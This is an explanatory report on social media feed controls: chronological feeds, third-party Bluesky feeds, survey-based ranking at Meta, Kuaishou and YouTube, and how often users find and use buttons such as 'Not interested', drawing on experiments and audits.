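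Sorting by time still favours accounts that post often. If someone follows nine accounts that post once a day and one that posts 21 times a day, the busy account fills 70% of their chronological feed (21 of 30 posts). Switching off X's ranker also removes its penalty for repeated posts by the same author.

In a chronological feed, the most recent post also benefits from being at the top. Greenwood and Garg (2026, *Paper Skygest*) built such a feed for posts about academic papers on Bluesky. Its users were four times as likely to like the first post in the feed as one that never appeared higher than fifth.

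Paper Skygest is a third-party feed. When someone opens it, Bluesky sends their identifier to the researchers' server, which returns a list of posts for Bluesky to display. The server searches posts from accounts the person follows for ones that link to a site hosting papers or contain at least three relevant keywords. Other feed makers can use any rules they like, because Bluesky doesn't restrict what goes on the list. Users can keep several feeds side by side, and Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023) says they can remove Discover, the company's own recommended feed.

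### Three months without the ranking

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, during the US presidential election, a team of academics and Meta researchers gave a random group of consenting users chronological feeds, while a comparison group kept the default ranked feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023.

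The figures below come from the research team's statement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The changes are relative, so a 15.2% rise from 13.5% gives about 15.6%.

| Type of content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
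| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, this amounts to nearly two more posts from untrustworthy sources in every hundred, and one or two fewer uncivil ones. People also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, untrustworthy content rose because Meta's ranker demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation and the chronological feed did not.

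People also spent less time on the platforms. Participants with the default feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Dividing 1.37 by 1.73 gives 0.79, a reduction of about 21%. (Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* mistakenly gives the reduction as 73%.)

The chronological feed did not significantly change how far apart people were on policy, how much they disliked the other party, or what they knew about politics. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested that three months may have been too short, or that people get political information from many other places. The experiment changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends mostly still had ranked feeds and could pass on what they found there, so the results can't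 show what would happen if everyone switched.

### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's default feed was unusual during the experiment because Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranking to reduce the spread of misinformation after the election. Using separate data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. More than half of the experiment took place in that period. A chronological feed would look worse against this stricter ranking than against the usual one.

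A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The chronological feed had 1.688 times as much untrustworthy content as the default feed. If the emergency changes reduced the default feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ratio without them would have been

1.688 × 0.76 ≈ 1.28

or an increase of 28% instead of 69%. If the changes took effect only on 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the increase would have been about 46%. On either assumption, the chronological feed still has more untrustworthy content, but the difference is much smaller.

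The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news articles from outlets rated poorly for accuracy, while the experiment counted all posts from sources with at least two misinformation reports against them. Election misinformation may also have surged temporarily, which could have exaggerated the drop.

Guess and colleagues replied that their overall conclusions stand. They agreed that the results apply only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, and noted that the original paper had mentioned this limitation, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had publicly disclosed the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

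The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how the chronological feed would compare with Facebook's ordinary ranking. Users have a similar problem, because platforms can change their rankers without announcing it. A person who tries the chronological feed one month and finds it worse than the ranked feed might find it better a few months later.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, called Following, and the algorithmic For You feed. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

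The experiment therefore tested switches in both directions. The researchers compared people who turned the algorithm on with others who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who turned it off with others who kept it on. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
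| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, but none in the last column is. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significance in the last column, since 3,759 people took part in the comparison for turning the algorithm off and 1,206 in the one for turning it on.

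The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimated effect of turning it off was 0.02, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been about −0.12. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

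The two feeds showed quite different posts. News organisations supplied 27% of the first 100 posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, nearly five times as many as the average post in the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects were one-sided partly because of the accounts people follow. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed. To test this explanation, the researchers checked what participants would have seen in that feed at the end of the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent that time on the algorithmic feed than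 for those who had stayed on the chronological one.

A chronological feed removes the current ranking, but earlier ranking influenced which accounts the user follows. To remove that influence too, users have to go through the list and unfollow accounts. TikTok's and Instagram's resets don't remove it, because they keep the followed accounts.

The effects may also be one-sided because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study react differently to an algorithm from people who had left the default on. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded traits such as a desire for control. X has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023, so the political direction of the effect may have changed.

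### A different feed or a better one

These experiments show that switching off a personalised feed can change it greatly, but whether people get what they want depends on why they switched. On the 2023 figures, someone who left X's algorithmic feed to see more news would have seen more. Someone who left Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 to avoid insults would have seen fewer of them, but someone who left to avoid misinformation would probably have seen more of it. Facebook's ranking was promoting some things these people disliked and holding back others, and switching it off removed both effects.

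A chronological feed would also have mixed results for the person who is tired of car crash videos. It would remove crash videos from channels they don't follow, but it would show them everything from the crash channels they do follow, including videos the ranker might have left out after enough "Not interested" presses.

Some people who dislike engagement-based ranking still want help choosing what to read. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports interviews with users of Mastodon, a social network whose main feeds are chronological. Participants generally preferred chronological feeds, but some wanted recommendations to highlight what they had missed when they hadn't checked their feeds for a while. An on/off switch can't offer them personalised ranking with a goal other than engagement.

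The drop in time spent is also hard to interpret. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that users reposted less on average but spread their reposts more evenly over the accounts they followed. A platform would count the lower total as a loss, but a user who wanted to hear from more of their friends might not. Likewise, the people who spent 21% less time in the 2020 experiment may have been bored or glad to have the time back.

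In Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*, Tucker said that people with the chronological feed on Facebook used Instagram more, and that people with it on Instagram used TikTok more. This suggests that at least some of them were bored. They could return to a personalised feed by opening another app, without changing the setting.

### Staying switched

Neither experiment shows how many people would return to the personalised feed if left to themselves. In the X study, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, but they were reminded twice and paid $2.50 for keeping to it and completing the final survey. The 24% who were already using the chronological feed are better evidence that some people will choose it and stay, because they weren't paid to use it and it wasn't the default. That figure is for active users who had signed up to a survey panel,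 so it may be lower among X users in general.

Sometimes the app switches people back to the personalised feed. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, reports a ruling that Meta had failed to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Someone who didn't notice the switch could easily conclude that the chronological feed was no different from the personalised one. The switch would also make usage figures misleading, since a platform could count these people as having chosen to go back.

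People who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. In the X study, they were slightly older, used X more often, and were more likely to have a college education (63% versus 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% versus 68%). Comparing them with other users would mix up the effects of the feed with those of these differences.

Random assignment solves that problem, but most of the people it moved to a chronological feed had not asked for one. People who choose to switch probably have a reason, and may already follow the accounts they most want to see, so the feed could suit them better than it suited the average participant. To find out, researchers could recruit people who want to switch, make a random half of them wait two months, and ask both groups whether they are seeing what they hoped to see.

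### Choosing somebody else's ranker

Third-party feeds let people choose a different set of rules instead of only switching personalisation on or off. Bluesky has many of these feeds, but most have few or no likes. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 feeds in January 2026. About 44% had no likes. The median among the rest was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

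The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total. This figure equals the average number of likes multiplied by the number of feeds with any likes, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as the number of people who liked a feed. Someone who liked five feeds is therefore counted five times. Even if every like came from a different person, only about 4% of the 33.2 million accounts in the data would have liked a feed.

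Likes are a poor measure of how many people use a feed, because people can read one without liking it and Bluesky doesn't publish how many do. Many accounts are also rarely active. Bluesky had about 40 million users in October 2025 but only a little over a million on a given day, so the share of regular users who have liked a feed could be much higher than 4%.

Server records for Paper Skygest, a feed on Bluesky, show that an average of 1,029 people opened it each day between March and September 2025, or about 0.1% of Bluesky's daily users. Roughly half of its users largely stopped after the first week, but the others were using it only slightly less after 16 weeks than in their second week. That is good retention for a specialised feed, but it doesn't show that these people had stopped using Bluesky's own feeds, which they could swipe back to at any time.

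Many of the feeds are also fairly crude. Nearly all of the 24 feed makers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed relied on keywords, and some admitted they didn't know exactly how their filters worked and avoided changing the settings. Feed makers also lack Bluesky's detailed data on users' behaviour, which makes it harder to personalise a feed or notice when it is going wrong. Most run their feeds as an unpaid hobby. A user who dislikes a feed can leave it with a swipe, but then has to find another whose maker wants the same things.

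## Surveys that ask users what they value

Platforms ask a small number of users whether a post was satisfying or worth their time, then use the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. In company tests, ranking with these predictions has improved survey ratings by about 0.5% to 7%, but a user who answers a survey may see no change. In an audit of Twitter, ranking posts by what users said they wanted made their feeds less hostile, mostly by removing hostility towards their own political side.

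### From an answer to a ranking score

On Facebook Reels, Meta asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. It reduces each rating to a yes or a no, which loses detail but makes inconsistent ratings easier to learn from. A small model then learns to predict the answer from the main ranker's existing predictions and data about the user's behaviour and the video. It can estimate an answer for any user and any video, including for people who have never seen a survey.

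The estimate becomes one more term in the weighted sum that produces the ranking score. As with the gun and tax articles, the weight on this term can decide which item ranks higher. The platform chooses that weight, and Meta doesn't disclose the weight it uses.

When Meta's survey model marked a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with Meta's earlier rule. More than a third of the model's matches are still wrong.

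*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms already used surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared).

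Weak predictions of survey answers can still improve a feed over thousands of posts, even though the prediction for any one post is little better than a guess. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average.

### Twenty answers per million items

Suppose a platform attaches a survey to one in every 1,000 items it shows, and 2% of people respond. A million items would produce

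1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 20 answers

Kuaishou does somewhat better. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that it shows surveys with about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of people respond. That gives fewer than 100 answers per million views.

A large platform can still collect many survey answers in total, but very few from each person. De Toni and colleagues studied Kuaishou users who watched an average of 7,417 videos in a month. At fewer than 100 answers per million videos, the average user would answer less than one survey a month, and at 20 per million, about one every seven months.

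A survey answer affects what users see on average more than it affects the respondent's own feed. Suppose someone who is tired of car crashes rates a crash video badly in a survey. The model combines this answer with thousands of others and may learn that people who watch such videos to the end without pressing "like" are often dissatisfied. It would then lower the videos' scores for everyone who behaves that way, whether or not they answered a survey. If most similar viewers say they enjoy crash videos, one bad rating will make almost no difference, even to the feed of the person who gave it.

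With so few answers, a model that learns from everything at once may also pay them little attention. Li and colleagues therefore train a small, separate part of Kuaishou's model on the surveys. The main ranker can use the output of this part, but training on behaviour can't overwrite it. Another step in the training pushes the main ranker to put videos that people found satisfying above ones they didn't. The system learns by reducing

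total error = behaviour error + λ₁ × survey error + λ₂ × alignment error

Here λ₁ sets how much the survey predictions count in training, and λ₂ sets how strongly the main ranker must follow them. The company chooses both. When someone opens the app, only the main ranker's score decides the order, so the survey has no separate term in the sum.

Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video. This makes the answers better informed, but the model gets no survey data about videos that people skip immediately.

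### What YouTube and Facebook ask

YouTube began using surveys to find the videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. According to Arab News, YouTube's engineers wanted to prevent the bad feelings that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. More recently, YouTube's Todd Beaupré told an interviewer that the company tries to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal. YouTube's *Recommendations* doesn't specify how much weight the survey answers have in the ranking.

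Facebook's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) describes research in which people said that posts could matter to them even if they didn't like, comment on or share them. Facebook responded by adding viewing time, another implicit signal, to its ranking.

Later surveys had a more direct role. In *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), Facebook said it would predict which links people would find worthwhile by using survey answers about which posts were worth their time. In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), it said it would aim to put posts like those rated worthwhile higher in the feed and posts like those not rated worthwhile closer to the bottom. Meta's *Ranking and Content* still lists the "worth your time" survey among the sources of the company's predictions.

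### Effects on ranking and retention

The 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that using predicted survey answers to rank posts changes what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Surveys can also show whether other controls are helping. In 2022, Facebook added to its ranking a prediction of whether people would dislike a post, based partly on how people used the "X" in the corner of posts, and "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

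The evidence on retention, or whether people keep using a platform, was weaker. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but some of their other models weren't. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

Meta and Kuaishou have published results from adding survey models to their existing systems. The table shows the relative changes. Kuaishou tested its model in two parts of its service.

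| | Meta | Li and colleagues, first setting | Li and colleagues, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good survey ratings | +5.4% | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Bad survey ratings | −6.84% | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Engagement | +5.2% in total | +0.56% watch time | +0.46% watch time |
| Seven-day retention | Improved, no figure given | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These are small changes. If 60% of Kuaishou's respondents had been satisfied before, a 0.93% increase would bring the figure to about 60.6%. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) points out that small gains are normal on a platform that engineers have been tuning for years. It reports further gains from correcting for bias in satisfaction data, but it measures "user satisfaction" by retention, viewing time, likes and similar behaviour, so a system built to look beyond engagement can still be judged by it.

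Engagement rose along with survey ratings in these tests, so the platforms didn't have to choose between them. But companies have little reason to launch or publicise a change that makes people happier and less active, so the published tests may be unusually favourable.

The Kuaishou tests lasted only a week, which may be too short. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. That change used a quality score instead of a survey, but a survey term that discouraged the same videos could easily have the same delayed effect.

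It is also hard to show that better-rated posts make people happier with a platform as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes don't affect overall satisfaction enough for experiments to detect. Even Facebook's major shift towards "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5% in a 2018 test.

### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

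Company tests show what happens when surveys have a small influence on ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what might happen if surveys determined the ranking. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they asked 806 American Twitter users about posts from their own feeds.

The study ran for two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one, and the researchers scored "Yes" as 1, "Indifferent" as 0 and "No" as −1. The study collected 1,730 sets of answers, some of them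 from people who took part more than once.

The algorithm's tweets scored 0.526 on average and the chronological ones 0.507. That difference equals about one tweet in 50 getting a "Yes" instead of an "Indifferent". For political tweets, the algorithm scored lower than the chronological feed, 0.465 against 0.519. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so it was much better at holding their attention than at choosing tweets they said they wanted.

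The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest, breaking ties at random. Its average score was 0.89, but the score was bound to rise because they had selected the tweets by their ratings.

The next table compares three feeds with the chronological feed, in standard deviations. The figures come from the appendix to the 2023 version of the paper by Milli, Carroll and colleagues. The last column shows a variant in which the researchers took half a point off any tweet that was hostile towards a political side.

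| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by users' ratings | Ratings with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking by users' ratings removed most of the anger and hostility that the algorithm had added. The resulting feed was no calmer than the chronological one, perhaps because the algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets.

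The feed also favoured the user's own political side. It contained fewer tweets from the other side than either of the original feeds. Hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer tweets attacking the user's side, which was the kind of hostility users mainly objected to. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, almost the same as the 34% in the algorithm's feed.

The feed gave people more of what they had asked for, which is a success in one sense. But it is a problem if people also need to know what their political opponents think, or if a feed full of attacks on those opponents makes politics worse.

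The penalty for hostility cut attacks on the other side to 17% of political tweets and left the average rating almost unchanged, at 0.90. A hostile tweet that someone wanted still scored 0.5, so it ranked above any tweet they were indifferent to. The penalty therefore affected only the order of tweets with the same rating. The researchers, not the users, decided that hostility should count against a tweet.

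The experiment had only about 18 different tweets per person to choose from. A platform could search millions and might find civil posts from the other political side that people would welcome. About 77% of participants leaned left. The researchers also simulated the new feed instead of having people use it, so we don't know how long participants would have stayed on it or what people would have started posting to do well in it.

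### When behaviour reveals an impulse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation for why people spend time on posts they don't value. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

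In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the considered side wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may keep the person watching anyway, with probability p for each item. The researchers call p "moreishness". An item has an average value of v to the considered side while it is still interested, and nothing afterwards. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person could have been doing instead. The expected session length and net benefit are

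length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the items they watched on impulse. The results for four kinds of feed, with v = 1.5 and W = 1, are below.

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
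| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.667 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle feeds both lengthen the session from five items to seven, but one leaves the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. In the last case, the user would be better off doing something else than visiting, so they stay away. As the platform made the feed more moreish, engagement would rise and then suddenly collapse.

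This happens in the model even if the platform cares only about users' wellbeing. Surveys could help by adding the missing information. In the longer session on the moreish feed, about two of the seven items are worth nothing to the user's considered side, and a user who answered a survey honestly could report that.

In the model, some impulsive viewing can be harmless, because posts that appeal to impulse may also be more valuable. The model still assumes that the considered side's preferences are the real ones. That seems right for the person giving up betting, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys silly videos and feels they ought to prefer documentaries.

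Newer evidence from X suggests that some kinds of behaviour are more misleading than others about what users value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others and respect for tradition, and compared these with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to favour the posts among these that matched less well (correlation −0.15). In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats, while Republicans had a slight match.

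Likes and reposts generally matched people's stated values. Replies matched them much less, probably because people also reply to posts they want to argue with. This part of the study is based on only 961 actions by 149 people, and it doesn't show that replies caused the mismatch. If they did, the mismatch may be smaller now, because X has since cut the weight of replies relative to likes.

### Why the answers can mislead too

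Economists have often trusted what people do more than what they say. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. People may also report the preferences they wish they had. For example, someone might ask for more foreign news and less celebrity gossip, then skip the foreign news and read gossip on another app.

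The setting can also affect the answers. Participants in the Twitter audit also had to say whether political tweets were hostile and how each tweet made them feel, so they may have judged the tweets more strictly than they would have while scrolling. Kuaishou's survey, by contrast, appears while the video is playing, so people may answer in the impulsive state that the survey is supposed to correct for. Li and colleagues checked their survey by confirming that satisfied people also engaged more with the video. This suggests that the answers aren't random, but it can't show whether the survey or the behaviour is right when they disagree, which is when a survey is most useful.

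Small changes in wording can affect answers too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants had often found that people answered differently when asked whether a post made them angry and whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, people rarely chose anything below 4. This may be why one YouTube survey offered "not good" and four positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

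A company can also word a survey question to get a particular result. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but in that case the survey made it seem that users backed a decision the company had already made.

Survey results also depend on who replies. Platforms can choose at random whom to ask, which is an advantage over buttons, since a small group of people accounts for most button use. But if 98% of the people asked ignore the survey, the ones who answer are no longer a random sample. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 people who like a video and 1,000 who dislike it. If 1% of the first group and 3% of the second respond, the platform gets 10 good ratings and 30 bad ones. It would conclude that only a quarter of viewers liked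 the video, when half of them did.

Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. This works if, for example, young people respond less often but those who do respond have opinions typical of young people. It doesn't work in the example above, where people's opinion of the video determines whether they respond. To find out how serious this problem is, a platform could pay a random group to answer and compare their ratings with those of unpaid respondents.

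## Whether people find, use and understand the controls

An estimated 44% of adult YouTube users in the United States don't know that the "Not interested" button exists, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues, the Michigan researchers who also audited it. A control can only change the feeds of people who know about it and use it, so its average effect across a platform is

average effect = share who know of it × share of those who use it × average effect for users

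Among people who knew of "Not interested" and had been shown videos they didn't want, 83% had used it. If awareness is also 56% among everyone with unwanted recommendations, about 46% of that group had used the button (0.56 × 0.83). If all of those users got the 88% reduction from the Michigan audit, the average reduction across the group would be about 41%. With the 11% from Mozilla's experiment, it would be about 5%. The 41% figure is far too optimistic, because the audit's sock puppets had up to 40 chances to press the button, while the survey counted anyone who had ever pressed it.

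Comparing people who use a control with people who don't can give a misleading estimate of the last term. Milli (2021) checked comparisons of this kind against randomised experiments on online platforms. Even after statistical adjustments for likely differences between the groups, nearly all the comparisons had the opposite sign from the experiment, so they would have made a helpful feature look harmful, or a harmful one look helpful. The same could easily happen with "Not interested". People press it because they get unwanted videos, so their feeds may look worse than other people's even if the button works.

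### What YouTube users know and believe

The Michigan team recruited 300 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 274 who passed three attention checks. The sample was younger than YouTube's adult audience, so the researchers weighted the answers by age and gender. They showed participants pictures of the buttons, so nobody had to know what the buttons were called.

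| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it on unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Removal from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew of the button and had come across unwanted videos. The ratings come only from those who had also used it.

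The button that users rated highest was also the least known. "Dislike" is on the video player, while "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are in a three-dot menu.

Users' ratings contradict the Michigan audit, in which "Not interested" worked better than "Don't recommend channel". But they largely agree with Mozilla's experiment, in which "Don't recommend channel" worked best and removal from the watch history came second. The agreement makes sense because the survey respondents had presumably pressed the buttons now and then during ordinary viewing, as Mozilla's volunteers did. Users can also tell more easily whether "Don't recommend channel" has worked, because they only have to notice whether the channel has gone.

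The ratings are rough. Within the margin of error, the rating for "Not interested" could be anywhere from 3.1 to 3.7, and the rating for "Don't recommend channel" from 3.8 to 4.4. Only 48 people rated removal from the watch history. A rating of 4 out of 5 also doesn't correspond to any particular reduction in unwanted videos.

### A button in plain sight

Rejecting a recommendation with YouTube's own controls takes at least two clicks, compared with one for the "Stop Recommending" button that Mozilla gave to five of its six groups of volunteers.

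People with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos they watched, compared with 37 for those without it. That difference was not statistically significant, because some people gave far more feedback than others. When Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference was strongly significant.

Excluding people based on how much feedback they gave is not ideal, because the button affects how much they give. But the button probably pushed some people over the limit of 50, and removing them would make the button look less useful than it was. The doubling is therefore likely to be real. The button also didn't significantly reduce the number of videos people watched, which might have been a concern for a platform.

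Mozilla's volunteers were unusually keen to give feedback, doing so 37 times per 1,000 videos even without the extra button. On Kuaishou, 60% of the users who flagged anything in a month flagged at most one video in a thousand. The apps and the types of feedback differ, but such a wide gap suggests that ordinary users would give feedback much less often than Mozilla's volunteers did. A more visible button might still double the rate among ordinary users.

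### Looking for a setting on Facebook

Settings that aren't attached to a post are harder to find. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) showed 75 people a list of 35 Facebook settings, 11 of them invented, and asked which ones existed. About half did no better than guessing. They then asked another 36 people to find real settings on Facebook, and all of them struggled with at least one.

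When the researchers guided the same 36 people through the settings, 94% changed something. This shows that people can find a use for settings they wouldn't have come across on their own, although someone sitting with a researcher may feel expected to change something. Facebook has also changed a good deal since then.

A usability audit of YouTube by the design group Simply Secure, which Liu and colleagues summarise, found some of the same problems. Several controls were hard to reach, and the messages that appeared after people used them were vague. Some users avoided the controls because they didn't know what would happen or thought they couldn't undo it.

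Someone who has learned to use the controls on one app may not find them on another. *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, published by the Annenberg School for Communication in November 2026, describes doctoral student Cameron Moy's review of the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy identified nine common types of control, but what each platform offers varies widely. Moy also wrote that little is understood about how the platforms label content or how the controls change feeds. The review covers which controls the apps offer, so it can't show how many teenagers use them.

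### The missing usage figures

No major platform appears to publish the share of its users who press "Not interested" or edit their topics. When Instagram's Your Algorithm reached all US users in December 2025, RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New “Your Algorithm” Controls For U.S. Reels Users* reported that Meta saw the feature mainly as reassurance, because users rarely adjust such controls. The article gives no quotation or source for this, and Meta does not appear to have said it publicly.

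The remark about low use most likely comes from a trade journalist's opinion. A Social Media Today column on the feature makes the same points in similar words, but presents them as the columnist's own view. In a launch post quoted in BetaNews' *Meta is giving all US Instagram users control over the Reels algorithm*, Meta's Chris Cox called the tool "a big step towards a more controllable experience". The remark may well be true, but it isn't evidence from Meta's data.

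By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision, a related control, switched on, according to unnamed sources in a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Fewer than 10% of the parents involved had changed any of their child's settings, so parents had adjusted the settings of fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram. Use of "Not interested" is probably higher, because rejecting a video takes less effort than supervising a child. On Kuaishou, about 29% of users flagged at least one video in a month.

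### What people expect a press to do

The best evidence on what people mean when they press "Not interested" is *Why Social Media Users Press “Not Interested”* (Hong, 2025), a master's thesis based on interviews with 28 Instagram users. Each had pressed the button more than twelve times in the past year. Instagram keeps a record of these presses, so the interviewees could look at the posts they had rejected and explain why.

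Their reasons for rejecting posts varied. Some rejected posts they found sexual or discriminatory. One person rejected posts about the college entrance exam because taking it had been traumatic, and another rejected posts about a personality type because it was an ex-girlfriend's. Several worried about what someone glancing at their screen would think of them. Others had nothing against the content, such as dance challenges, but were tired of seeing so much of it. One person kept watching craft videos as if mesmerised, then regretted the time spent.

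Instagram gets the same signal in all these cases, but each needs a different response. The person with bad memories of the exam would probably be happiest if those posts disappeared. The one who was tired of dance challenges just wanted fewer. The first person enjoys dance but had also rejected a dancer's post because of the style, so showing them less dance in general would make their feed worse.

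Participants mostly expected that pressing a button would affect only their own feeds, and many liked this because they didn't want to harm a creator or hide a post that other people might enjoy. This belief may be wrong on some platforms. X has said that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A few of Hong's participants wanted a wider effect and pressed "Not interested" on posts they thought could harm others, because reporting the posts seemed too severe, too much work or pointless.

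Many participants thought the button didn't work or worked only sometimes, and had theories about why. Some believed watching a Reel to the end cancelled out a press, so they tried to reject posts without opening them. One thought five presses should be enough to remove a type of content. Another sometimes searched the feed for more posts to reject, to try to "beat the algorithm". Others thought there were simply too many similar posts, or that Instagram didn't care what they wanted.

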